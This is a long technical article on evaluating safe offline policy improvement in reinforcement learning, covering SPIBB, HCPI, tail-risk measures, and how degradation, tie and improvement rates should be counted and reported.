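# Measuring the Risk of Ending Up Worse Than the Baseline in Offline Policy Improvement

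## Why a higher average return is not enough when a policy is learned from logged data

Offline policy improvement is the training of a new decision policy from a fixed log of past behaviour, to replace the policy now in use. A hospital may hold records of how its clinicians adjusted a life-support machine, or a power company may hold years of readings from a turbine controller. Both want to learn a better policy from those records without letting a half-trained algorithm experiment on patients or turbines. Researchers call the general problem offline (or batch) reinforcement learning. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) give gas turbine control as a typical case, because nobody can explore on the real system or a simulation of it, which also makes it hard to judge how good the learned policy is.

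A method can do well at this on average and still, now and then, produce a policy worse than the one it replaces.

### A grid of 25 cells

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities do not depend on earlier history.

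*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a 5×5 grid and has to reach the top right corner. The agent can choose to go up, down, left or right, but the floor is slippery, so it moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0.

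A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the total reward of one episode, here with a discount factor of 0.95, so each step of delay reduces the final reward by 5%. The return is about 0.6 after ten steps of delay and about 0.4 after eighteen. Because the floor is slippery, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. A policy's performance is its expected return in the true environment. In this grid, the baseline, which is the policy now in use, has a performance of 0.4, and the best possible policy has a performance of 0.6. An update can therefore improve performance by at most 0.2, but a policy that never reaches the goal would reduce it by 0.4.

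The baseline is also the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that collected the data. It crossed the grid for a number of episodes, and the log records each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The simplest offline method, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, estimates an MDP from the log by counting. If an action in some cell led to a certain neighbour in 30 of 40 logged attempts, the estimated probability is 0.75. The method then computes the optimal policy for the estimated MDP. With unlimited data on every action in every cell, that policy would perform at 0.6.

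A log is finite, and another week of logging would have produced a different one. A run consists of collecting a fresh log, training a new policy on it and measuring that policy's performance. To take invented numbers, if 95 of 100 runs produce a policy that performs at 0.55 and five produce one that performs at 0.05, the average is 0.525. This is comfortably above the baseline, and a paper that reported only averages would record a success. But the person deploying the policy has one log and gets one policy, and in one case out of twenty they replace a working system with one that has an eighth of its performance. A run that ends below the baseline is a degradation, and the number of degradations can't be determined from the average alone. Basic RL behaved much like this in the actual gridworld, where it beat the baseline on average but fairly often learned a catastrophic policy.

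### How a lucky entry in the log becomes a bad policy

Laroche and colleagues trace these failures to actions the baseline takes very rarely. Even in a big log, some state-action pairs (one particular action in one particular state) appear once or twice. The rules of the grid are enough to work out what can happen next.

In the cell immediately to the left of the goal, the correct move is "right", and "left" is a terrible one. Suppose the baseline chose "left" there exactly once in the whole log, and that time the agent slipped the opposite way, as it does 5% of the time, and reached the goal for a reward of 1. Counting from this single attempt gives an estimate that "left" always leads to the goal. The log may also contain two hundred attempts at "right", which put its estimated success rate close to the true 75% and its estimated value below 1. The algorithm therefore picks "left". In the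 real grid, the resulting policy moves away from the goal three times out of four when it reaches this cell, and does the same when it comes back.

The overestimate also spreads to neighbouring cells, because an algorithm of this kind computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. The policy then steers the agent towards the bad cell instead of along the genuine route from below. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains more generally that value estimates for actions with little data rely on extrapolation, and that their errors spread when those estimates are used to update other values.

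The grid has 96 state-action pairs outside the goal. If twenty of them had one logged attempt each, and each attempt had a 5% chance of a misleading slip, the chance of at least one such slip would be 64%. Many of these slips would do little harm, since some cells hardly matter to the route. But the algorithm searches for the highest estimates, and a lucky slip produces a high estimate.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, isolate this selection effect in a problem with only one state. Each action has a true mean reward, each observation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate for an action is the average of its observations. Each estimate is right on average, so the errors would cancel out over many datasets if the action were chosen independently of the data. But the greedy rule uses the same data to choose the action with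 the highest estimate, so it disproportionately chooses actions whose estimates are too high. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. In their model, an action with a true mean of 0 and a single observation has a higher estimate than an action with a true mean of 0.5 and a hundred observations in about 31% of datasets. If the worse action also has a hundred observations, this happens in about one in 5,000 datasets. The problem gets worse with more states and more steps, because it is harder for a log to cover every state-action pair often enough.

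An algorithm that could act in the environment would correct this overestimate. It would try "left" again, the agent would move away from the goal, and the estimate would fall. Online methods therefore often inflate uncertain estimates on purpose to encourage exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this optimism backfires offline, where no new data can correct it, and produces a policy that chooses poorly supported actions and fails when deployed.

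The estimated value of the new policy does not reveal the problem either, because the same accident has inflated it. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated refugee placement, designing the simulation so that no way of assigning people to cities could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation, which scores a policy with a model fitted to past data, still showed employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. Bansak and colleagues, whose method the simulation copied, have since developed estimates that do not depend on such a model. Using one part of the data for learning and another for evaluation deals with random noise of the kind in the gridworld example, but Bastani and colleagues show that systematic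 errors in the fitted model can also produce false gains. Their problem is simpler than the grid because it involves a single decision per person.

### What a person deploying a policy would want to require

People estimate the parameters of an MDP from data, so a policy's real performance often differs a good deal from what its designer expected. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) proposed percentile criteria to address this problem. In the version given in the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the task is to find a policy together with the highest performance level y that the policy reaches with a chosen high probability.

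That level is absolute, and someone replacing a working system cares more about the comparison with that system. Laroche and colleagues therefore start from a version tied to the baseline, which is the safe policy improvement objective:

maximize the expected performance of the new policy,

subject to P(performance of new policy ≥ performance of baseline − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The tolerance ζ (zeta) is the largest loss the operator will accept, in the same units as performance. The error level δ (delta) is the maximum share of cases in which the new policy may lose more than ζ. With ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 in the gridworld, the new policy may perform below 0.35 in at most 1% of cases.

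The meaning of "case" depends on the formulation. Laroche and colleagues treat the log as fixed and take the probability over the environments that could plausibly have produced it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) states the inequality for the one true environment, so the probability is over the logs that environment could produce. An experiment that redraws the log many times, like the imaginary hundred runs above, measures this second kind of risk.

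The constraint is weaker than the word "safe" suggests. Galesloot and colleagues note that ζ is slack, so the new policy need not improve on the baseline at all. When ζ is 0.05, a policy that always performs 0.04 below the baseline satisfies the constraint. Returning the baseline unchanged satisfies it even at ζ = 0, so only the maximization in the first line favors any change. The constraint also doesn't limit how bad the δ cases can be. In the example, performances of 0.34 and 0 count equally as violations. Galesloot and colleagues stress that the method assumes a safe baseline and doesn't guarantee safety in any absolute sense, so if the present policy is dangerous, a slightly better one may be dangerous too.

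How small δ should be depends largely on how long a mistake would last. Laroche and colleagues mention agents that run on large numbers of independent devices, which nobody can patch quickly. They also mention crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may become clear only after several years, so a bad update can stay in force until then. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe the same worry in business, where a product manager will not usually let an untested policy go live without some guarantee of its performance compared with the current one.

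### Keeping the baseline where the log is thin

Solving percentile problems exactly is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods use approximations. Some of them accept or reject the new policy as a whole. High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), for instance, releases a new policy only if it passes a statistical test on held-out data. Petrik and colleagues object that such methods waste information when the log has much more data for some states than for others, and they propose combining the learned policy with the baseline state by state.

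SPIBB (Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping), a method by Laroche and colleagues, uses counts to decide where the new policy must copy the baseline. "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline, not statistical resampling. The user picks a threshold, N∧. If a state-action pair appears in the log fewer than N∧ times, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those logged at least N∧ times. The algorithm then recomputes the values for the new policy and repeats this step until the policy stops changing. In the gridworld accident, "left" would keep the small probability the baseline gave it, however good its one logged outcome looked.

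Laroche and colleagues illustrate a single step with one state and four actions. The column for an unconstrained learner, which picks the action with the highest estimate, was added here for comparison.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Seen at least N∧ times? | Unconstrained | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
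| a3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action a4 looks best but has little data behind it. The unconstrained learner always chooses it. SPIBB leaves a1 and a4 at their baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 and moves the other 0.7 to a3, the better of the two well-sampled actions. If the estimates are right, the baseline is worth 2.6 in this state, SPIBB 3.0 and the unconstrained choice 4, so SPIBB's caution gives up 1 compared with the unconstrained choice. If a4 is really worth 0, the unconstrained choice falls to 0, the baseline to 1.8 and SPIBB to 2.2, which is still 0.4 above the baseline. SPIBB and the baseline take a4 equally often, so the error in its estimated value cancels when they are compared. The cancellation is less exact over many states and steps, but the rule is based on this idea.

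The threshold N∧ sets how cautious the rule is, from 0, where the rule has no effect, to infinity, where the output is the baseline. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) observe that people often set N∧ by hand because the sample sizes that theory requires are very large. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies the rule to the treatment of children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. Actions with too few records keep their baseline probabilities, and if no action in a state has enough records, the policy there is the baseline.

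The last column of the table shows Π≤b-SPIBB, a relaxed variant of the strict rule, Πb-SPIBB. The relaxed variant may lower the probability of a rarely seen action but may not raise it. It therefore drops a1, whose estimate is poor, and gives the extra 0.1 to a3, while a4 stays capped at 0.2. The resulting policy has an estimated value of 3.2, slightly higher than under the strict rule. But a1's estimate may be poor only because of bad luck. If its true value were 10, the baseline would be worth 3.5 in this state and the relaxed variant still 3.2, a degradation that the strict rule, at 3.9, would have avoided. Laroche and colleagues therefore have no safety guarantee for the relaxed variant, and Scholl and colleagues class it as a heuristic, although it was even safer than the strict rule in most of the original experiments.

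## Deciding what varies between runs: datasets, training seeds, episodes or environments

Suppose someone trains a new policy for the gridworld, where the baseline performs at 0.4, and reports a 10th percentile of 0.3, meaning that the worst 10% of results fall below 0.3. The percentile is calculated the same way whether those results come from different logs, repeated training on one log, or episodes of one policy, but the operator should respond differently to each. If one log in ten leads to a policy that bad, the operator should collect more data. If the log is fine but one training attempt in ten goes wrong on it, the operator should look for a more stable training algorithm. If a single, sound policy has a slow crossing in one episode out of ten, there may be nothing to fix.

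Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate variation over time within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes played with a fixed policy (rollouts). They measure the tail of each with CVaR, the average of the worst results. Their algorithms learn by acting in the environment, so they have no logged dataset to vary. Offline evaluation has to add the dataset as a source of variation, and experiments that cover many problems also add the environment.

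| What varies | What stays fixed | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Environment, baseline, amount of data | How often the method turns a log of this size into a bad policy |
| Training seed | The dataset | How much the result from this log depends on luck in training |
| Checkpoint | The dataset and the seed | How much depends on the moment training stops |
| Episode | One trained policy | How badly a single use can go: one patient, one drive |
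| Environment, generated at random | The method | How the method does on a whole class of problems |
| Environment, drawn from a posterior | The dataset and the policy trained on it | How likely this policy is to be worse than the baseline, given this log |

The training seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It determines things like the initial weights of a neural network and the order in which the algorithm samples the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. A posterior is a probability distribution over possible environments that combines prior assumptions with the logged data.

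The dataset row and the posterior row correspond to the two versions of the safe policy improvement constraint, the first for redrawn logs and the second for a fixed log. The two risks can differ, because a method might degrade on only 5% of logs and the log in hand could be one of them. Only the posterior risk is conditioned on that log, but it also depends on the prior.

### Drawing the log again

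An experimenter who owns a simulator can measure the dataset risk directly. The procedure of Laroche and colleagues comes down to two loops:

```
fix the environment, the baseline, the dataset size and the method
for i = 1 to D:
    run the baseline in the environment to collect dataset i
    for j = 1 to S:
        train a policy on dataset i with training seed j
        measure its performance in the true environment
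        record the performance together with i and j
```

The gridworld experiments used D = 100,000 for each dataset size, with sizes from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. One training run per dataset is enough because solving an estimated 25-state MDP uses no random numbers. Within a repetition, every method trained on the same dataset, so no method could score better because it received better data. The experiments on small problems took about a day on 100 processors.

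Repeating runs takes far more compute with neural networks. Laroche and colleagues also tested a simulated helicopter that has to fly to a corner of a square and earns between −1 and 10 depending on where it leaves the area. A single run with 10,000 logged transitions took around an hour on one graphics card, so they settled for 20 datasets with 15 trainings on each, or 300 runs per setting. Because those runs share only 20 independently drawn datasets, two unlucky datasets could supply all 30 runs in the worst 10% of the results. Recording i and j with each result lets a reader check for this. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2020), Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes later generated 1,000 datasets for each algorithm on the same task.

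Results from a single dataset can be misleading even when training is repeated many times, as a preliminary experiment by Laroche and colleagues shows. They trained ordinary DQN, a method in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, many times on one log of 10,000 transitions. The resulting policies differed greatly from seed to seed, and their average performance was 1.7. In the main experiment, which used many logs of the same size, the average was −0.5. The first log happened to suit DQN, which nobody could have known from that log alone. More seeds would not have revealed this, because they would only have made the estimate of average performance on that log more precise.

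Varying only the seed is still common because public benchmarks come with fixed data. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), for example, reports its main results as means and standard deviations over five seeds, and on the fixed benchmarks those seeds change only the randomness in training and evaluation. This spread is relevant to an operator who already has a log and is about to train on it. It does not measure how the results would change with another week's log, and neither would a 10th percentile over those seeds.

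Laroche and colleagues went to the other extreme in their second benchmark, randomly generating a new MDP, a new baseline and new datasets in each repetition. Simão and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 250,000 seeds. Varying the environment keeps a method from looking good only because it suits one particular grid. However, a run in the worst 1% may then come from an unlucky dataset or from an environment in which the method usually fails, and the operator of one particular turbine would want to know which.

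### Stopping at an arbitrary moment

In supervised learning, engineers usually stop training when the error on held-out examples starts to rise. Offline policy learning has no dependable equivalent, because engineers need to know how the new policy would do, but the held-out data come from the old one. Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a practitioner has to stop at a random point and deploy whatever policy exists then. They consider the mean a poor summary because it leaves out the risk of stopping at a bad moment.

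Their protocol imitates this random stopping. They test on the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant with complicated noise, using 16 fixed datasets generated by three baselines of different quality with varying amounts of random action. During training, they evaluate the current policy on the true benchmark at regular intervals, averaging ten rollouts each time. They keep the last 10% of these evaluations from each training run, pool them over five seeds, and report the 10th percentile of the pool.

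If performance keeps fluctuating late in training, a random draw from the late checkpoints is a reasonable model of the operator's uncertainty about how good the final policy is. This holds even if the operator fixes the number of training steps beforehand, because they still don't know whether the policy at step 100,000 is better or worse than the one at step 99,000.

However, the pooled 10th percentile doesn't show whether bad results came from one seed or several. With five seeds, each supplies a fifth of the pool, so one failed seed is enough to determine the 10th percentile. Swazinna and colleagues list a 10th percentile of −243 on one dataset for WSBC, a method that keeps the new policy's network weights close to the baseline's. On the two neighbouring datasets, with slightly less and slightly more random action, the figures are −68.9 and −62.9. The −243 could have come from one seed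 that failed completely or from scattered bad checkpoints across all five. The pooled percentile also excludes dataset risk, because each of the 16 datasets stays fixed.

Choosing the best checkpoint after testing all of them in the true environment is worse, since an offline operator can't do that. It also inflates the reported score, because the highest measurement is partly luck. If 20 checkpoints each succeed in half of all episodes and are tested for 100 episodes, each measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 9 points too high on average. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tests about 20 checkpoints for 100 episodes each and reports the mean of the last five, a rule fixed in advance. The best checkpoint scored 5.5 to 13.6 points higher than that mean, depending on the method, though some of the gap may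 be due to real differences between checkpoints.

The choice can also change a conclusion. *CuraEval* (2026) tests ways of selecting robot demonstrations before training. When the experimenters ran 50 rollouts per checkpoint and used the best checkpoint, selecting demonstrations by length appeared to raise success on one task from 76.7% to 86.7%. With the final checkpoint and 200 rollouts, success was 80.5% without selection and 79.5% with it. The checkpoint rule, the number of rollouts and the evaluation seed all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

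### Putting different environments on one scale

When the environment changes from run to run, raw performances are hard to compare. A performance of 0.5 may be excellent in one random MDP and a degradation in another. Laroche and colleagues and Simão and colleagues therefore rescale each result with the baseline and the optimal policy of its own environment:

normalized performance = (ρ − ρ_b) / (ρ* − ρ_b)

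Here ρ is the performance of the trained policy, ρ_b that of the baseline and ρ* that of the optimal policy. The baseline scores 0, the optimal policy scores 1, and a negative score means the policy is worse than the baseline. In the gridworld, where ρ_b is 0.4 and ρ* is 0.6, a policy at 0.55 scores 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. A policy at 0.05 scores −0.35/0.2 = −1.75, and one that never reaches the goal scores −2.

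The scale has a maximum of 1 but can go far below zero, because the denominator is the room left for improvement. When the baseline is nearly optimal, that room is tiny, so a small loss gives a large negative score. Suppose the optimal policy performs at 0.6 and a random policy at 0.2 (the 0.2 is invented). In their hardest setting, Laroche and colleagues place the baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal, which here is 0.56. A policy at 0.54 then scores −0.02/0.04 = −0.5. With a baseline only 10% of the way up, at 0.24, the same loss of 0.02 scores about −0.06. Laroche and colleagues remark that −0.5 is still a good performance in the hard setting, and in this example the policy that scores −0.5 is 85% of the way from random to optimal.

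Rescaling never changes the sign of a result, so the degradation rate stays the same. Within a single environment, percentiles and CVaR change only in units. Pooling environments with very different amounts of room for improvement can be misleading, because the worst 1% of normalized results may come mostly from environments where the baseline was almost optimal and the actual losses were small. In such cases, reporting the raw losses alongside the normalized ones is useful.

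Other papers put 0 at a point other than the baseline's score. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) scores a random policy as 0 and the optimal one as 100. On its smallest datasets for a machine-replacement problem, an existing method called SAC-N averages 84, while the policies that collected the data average 93. On a second problem, RiverSwim, SAC-N averages only 47, but the data-collecting policies average 5. SAC-N is therefore worse than the baseline on machine replacement and better on RiverSwim, even though its score is higher on machine replacement. If these averages are rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the optimal policy is 1, the 84 becomes (84 − 93)/(100 − 93), or about −1.3, and the 47 becomes about 0.44.

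### When the measurement itself is noisy

In a small MDP with known transition probabilities, an experimenter can compute a policy's performance exactly by solving a set of linear equations. The helicopter has continuous positions and speeds, so Laroche and colleagues had to estimate performance by running each policy for 10,000 steps and averaging its rewards. Because these estimates are noisy, their graphs show a CVaR curve for the baseline that is separate from its mean. The baseline is one fixed policy with one true performance, so the two curves would coincide if the measurement were perfect.

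Simão and colleagues report numbers for the same effect. Over repeated evaluations, the fixed baseline averages 2.27, with a 10th percentile of 2.22 and a 1st percentile of 2.18. If the noise is normally distributed, these percentiles lie 1.28 and 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so both imply a standard deviation of about 0.04. The table also lists how often each policy beat the baseline's average, and the baseline itself did so in 49.9% of evaluations.

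If a cautious method falls back on the baseline in every run, its true degradation rate and true probability of improvement are both 0, since ties count in neither. Noisy evaluation would give estimates of about 50% for both. An evaluator can avoid this error by checking whether the returned policy is identical to the baseline and recording a tie if it is.

Noise also widens the tail of policies that really do differ. If measurement errors are independent of performance, the variance of the recorded results is the sum of three parts:

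variance between datasets + average variance between seeds on one dataset + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of the return from one episode to the next and n is the number of independent episodes per evaluation. (The first part compares the datasets' true averages over all seeds.) Four times as many episodes halve the standard deviation of the noise, but they leave the other two parts alone. In the helicopter task the noise hardly matters for most comparisons: the 10th percentile of SPIBB trained on 3,000 transitions is 0.49 below its mean, about ten times the corresponding distance for the baseline. Averages over ten rollouts, as in the protocol of Swazinna and colleagues, could be a good deal noisier if single episodes vary much.

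Testing the same checkpoint twice shows how large the noise is. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports twelve pairs of repeat tests of a cheap robot arm on the same ten object placements, then examines whether training seeds differ by more than the noise can explain. For ACT, one of the four learning methods, the noise can explain the differences among the four seeds at each amount of training data. SmolVLA's seeds differ by more than that, mainly in whether the arm starts moving at all. Without the repeat tests, some seeds would have seemed to produce better policies than others with both methods.

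### Risk-averse learning has a different tail

A large literature on risk-averse reinforcement learning also uses percentiles and CVaR, but usually measures the tail over the episodes of one policy. The learner gives up some average return to improve the worst episodes. A policy can do well by this standard and badly when the tail is measured over datasets, or the reverse.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) contains an offline driving task that shows the difference between risk across runs and risk across episodes. A car can reach its target by a long, safe detour or by a shortcut through three hazardous cells. The shortcut is better on average, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. If the detour is the baseline and a learner that maximizes average return has plenty of data, it will choose the shortcut from practically every log. Nearly every run then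 beats the baseline in expected return, so the degradation rate across runs is close to zero even though the learned policy crashes in more than a quarter of its drives.

A learner that minimizes the CVaR of its losses over episodes rejects the shortcut once it knows the crash probability. But it has to estimate that probability from the log, and in the experiment it is unsafe as long as the log contains few observations of the hazard. If each hazardous cell appears k times in the log, the chance that the log contains no crash is 0.73 to the power k, which is 21% for five observations per cell and 4% for ten. In those logs the estimated crash probability is zero, so the shortcut looks safe even to a learner that minimizes losses only over the worst drives. An agent that instead plans with a set of crash probabilities that are plausible given the data stays safe throughout the experiment.

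Training with a risk-averse objective therefore doesn't measure risk across runs. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compares several such objectives, including CVaR, and reports each result as an average over five seeds. On one maze task, the CVaR objective has a higher average success rate than the ordinary expected return (54 ± 16 against 38 ± 7), but more than twice the spread.

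The gap between the two tails can be very wide. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) train agents by interaction, instead of from a log, to protect simulated computer networks. They train each agent 25 times, test every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes, and count compromised machines, so lower scores are better. For one of their reward schemes, with the defender moving first, the average score over all network sizes is 0.61 and the average over the worst 5% of episodes is 0.63, which suggests almost no risk. But on the largest network, with 50 machines, 24 of the 25 training runs found the perfect policy, with a score of 0, and the average over all 25 was 0.81, so the remaining run must have left about 20 machines compromised on average.

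## Computing the probability of beating the baseline

Once an experimenter has decided what varies between runs, the simplest way to summarize the results is to count them. Each trained policy performs better than the baseline, exactly as well, or worse. If ρ_i is the performance of the policy from run i, ρ_b the performance of the baseline and N the number of runs, then

probability of improvement = (number of runs with ρ_i > ρ_b) / N

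tie rate = (number of runs with ρ_i = ρ_b) / N

degradation rate = (number of runs with ρ_i < ρ_b) / N

The three shares sum to 1, so any two determine the third, but one alone doesn't determine the other two. This matters most for methods that can leave the baseline unchanged.

### Methods that often keep the baseline

HCPI, one of these methods, uses a fifth of the log to pick a candidate policy and the rest to test it (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*). If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Thomas et al. tried HCPI on Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task. The most cautious variant relies on a statistical bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of returns. With 50 logged trajectories, this variant never changed the policy, so its degradation rate and its probability of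 improvement were both zero. With 900 trajectories, it produced better policies.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets any safety requirement of this kind. Ranking methods by degradation rate alone will therefore put such an algorithm first.

Four invented methods show how much the rate can hide:

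| Method | Improvement | Tie | Degradation | Degradation among changed policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always changes the policy | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Often falls back | 20% | 79% | 1% | 5% |
| Nearly always falls back | 1% | 98% | 1% | 50% |
| Always falls back | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |

Two of these methods have a degradation rate of 1%, but one improves on the baseline twenty times as often as it does worse, while the other, when it changes the policy, improves on the baseline no more often than it does worse. The last column, the degradation rate divided by (1 − tie rate), shows this difference. It is also more relevant to someone who has run the method and received a new policy, since they know the run did not end in a fallback.

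The same thing happens with real data. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) tested ways of choosing among 2,949 policies for sending text messages to a company's users. A new policy had to at least maintain user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 observations and tests that are valid at any sample size, all five methods had an error rate of zero. But the new method, SNPL, recommended a change in 99.3% of simulations, and its rivals did so in at most 34%. Cho and colleagues call this share the detection rate, which equals 1 minus the fallback rate. It counts both good and bad changes, so readers also need the error rate to tell them apart.

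Their error rate is conditional on changing the policy, as in the last column of the table. In samples of up to 500 observations, with tests that are only approximately valid, it reached 44% for one of the rivals. If that rival changed the policy in a tenth of simulations, only 4.4% of all simulations would have ended in an error. Papers should state which denominator they use.

A fallback counts as a tie only if the baseline would stay in use. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* notes that some applications have to make a decision other than "No Solution Found", and in those applications an evaluator should record a failure to decide as a separate outcome. A tie can also occur without a fallback. If SPIBB changes the policy only in cells that the agent never reaches, performance stays exactly the same. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by recording both the performance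 and whether the policy changed.

### Moving the line with a tolerance

A tolerance ζ lowers the threshold from ρ_b to ρ_b − ζ. Suppose the baseline performs at 0.4 in the gridworld, and 1,000 runs return 700 policies that perform above 0.4, 150 that are the baseline itself, 120 that perform between 0.35 and 0.4, and 30 that perform below 0.35. The last two groups are worse than the baseline, so the degradation rate is 15%. With ζ = 0.05, only the last 30 runs violate the safety constraint, so the violation rate is 3%.

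The other 97% satisfy the constraint, but they include the 150 ties and the 120 small losses, so the probability of improvement is still 70%. Simão and colleagues accordingly describe SPIBB's guarantee as "approximate" safe policy improvement. An evaluator who uses a tolerance should report the violation rate in addition to the degradation rate, and should fix ζ before seeing the results. Otherwise, if the bad runs clustered at 0.34, the evaluator could choose a tolerance of 0.07 and count none of them as violations.

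Some papers set the tolerance as a proportion of the baseline's performance, as Cho and colleagues do with their 50% limit on costs. This works for quantities with a natural zero, such as money, but is riskier for an arbitrary reward. In the gridworld, the baseline performs at 0.4, so a 5% tolerance sets the threshold at 0.38. Adding 1 to the return of every episode does not change which policy is better, but it raises the baseline's performance to 1.4 and the threshold to 1.33, which is 0.33 on the old scale.

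### True performance or an estimate of it

The counts also depend on where ρ_b comes from. An operator seldom knows the baseline's true performance and has to estimate it from the log. In their HCPI experiments, Thomas and colleagues used such an estimate as the level a new policy had to reach. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) object in *CSPI-MT* that HCPI then treats the estimate as exact.

The error in estimating ρ_b can be substantial. Suppose single-episode returns in the gridworld have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the log contains 100 episodes. The estimate of ρ_b then has a standard error of 0.015. A new policy whose true performance is 0.39 is worse than the baseline, but it looks like an improvement whenever the estimate is below 0.39, which happens about a quarter of the time. If the experimenter estimates ρ_b once and reuses it for every run, all the runs share the same error,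 and adding runs does not reduce it.

*CSPI-MT* avoids the problem by testing the difference between the two policies on the same data. It deals with threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. If the baseline's cutoff is 0.5 and the candidate's is 0.6, the policies differ only for people with scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Only those people enter the estimated difference, so random variation in everyone else's outcomes doesn't affect it.

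An experimenter with a simulator can do better still by letting the method use the estimated baseline but scoring the result against the baseline's true performance. An operator running HCPI would have to use an estimate, so the measured degradation rate should include the resulting errors. Scoring the runs against the same estimate would hide those errors. Measuring ρ_b accurately also takes little compute compared with the rest of the experiment, because the experimenter can run the baseline for a million episodes once and reuse the result for every trained policy.

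### Comparing like with like

When the environment changes from run to run, each policy needs to be compared with the baseline in its own environment. Suppose the baseline scores 0.3 in one environment and 0.7 in another, and the trained policies score 0.35 and 0.75. Both policies are improvements, but the first would count as a degradation if it were compared with the average baseline score of 0.5.

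When comparing two methods, it also helps to pair their runs by training both on the same datasets. Suppose method A degrades on 100 of 1,000 datasets and method B on 80. These totals don't show whether the two methods fail on the same logs. If both fail on 70 datasets, A fails alone on 30 and B alone on 10, and the comparison depends on those 40 cases. The 70 shared failures probably reflect the logs more than either method. Pairing leaves each method's degradation rate unchanged, but here it halves the standard error of the difference between the two rates. The experimenter has to keep the result of every run, since the number of shared failures can't be recovered from the totals.

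### Near-ties in a noisy evaluation

An experimenter can tell whether a policy is identical to the baseline by comparing the two directly, without measuring performance, but a policy that differs slightly is harder to classify. In the helicopter task of Simão and colleagues, one evaluation of the baseline has a standard deviation of about 0.04. If another policy's evaluation is equally noisy and its true performance is 0.02 above the baseline, it will score below the baseline in about 31% of evaluations. Running four times as many episodes per evaluation would reduce this to 16%.

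These errors cancel only if small gains and small losses happen to be equally common. If a cautious method makes tiny improvements in nearly every run, noise makes many of them look like degradations, and the method looks dangerous. The remedy is to retest policies near the baseline with fresh episodes and report those still within the noise as undecided. "Undecided" is more accurate than "tied" because failing to find a difference doesn't show that performance is equal. Readers can add the undecided share to the degradation rate to get a worst case.

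### An experiment that reports gains, mistakes and improvements

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures for each method, a format other evaluations could copy. The value gain is the average difference in performance from the baseline, the mistake rate is the degradation rate, and the improvement rate is the share of policies strictly better than the baseline. Subtracting the mistake and improvement rates from one gives the tie rate.

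The simulation involves one decision per person, whether to treat them. Each person has five characteristics, and treatment helps if the sum of the first two is above 1 and harms otherwise. The learner first looks for the policy with the highest estimated value, along with others whose estimated values are almost as high. Where one of these near-optimal policies disagrees with the best one, the learner may abstain, in which case it receives a small bonus and the baseline decides instead. This resembles SPIBB, which also keeps the baseline only where the evidence is weak.

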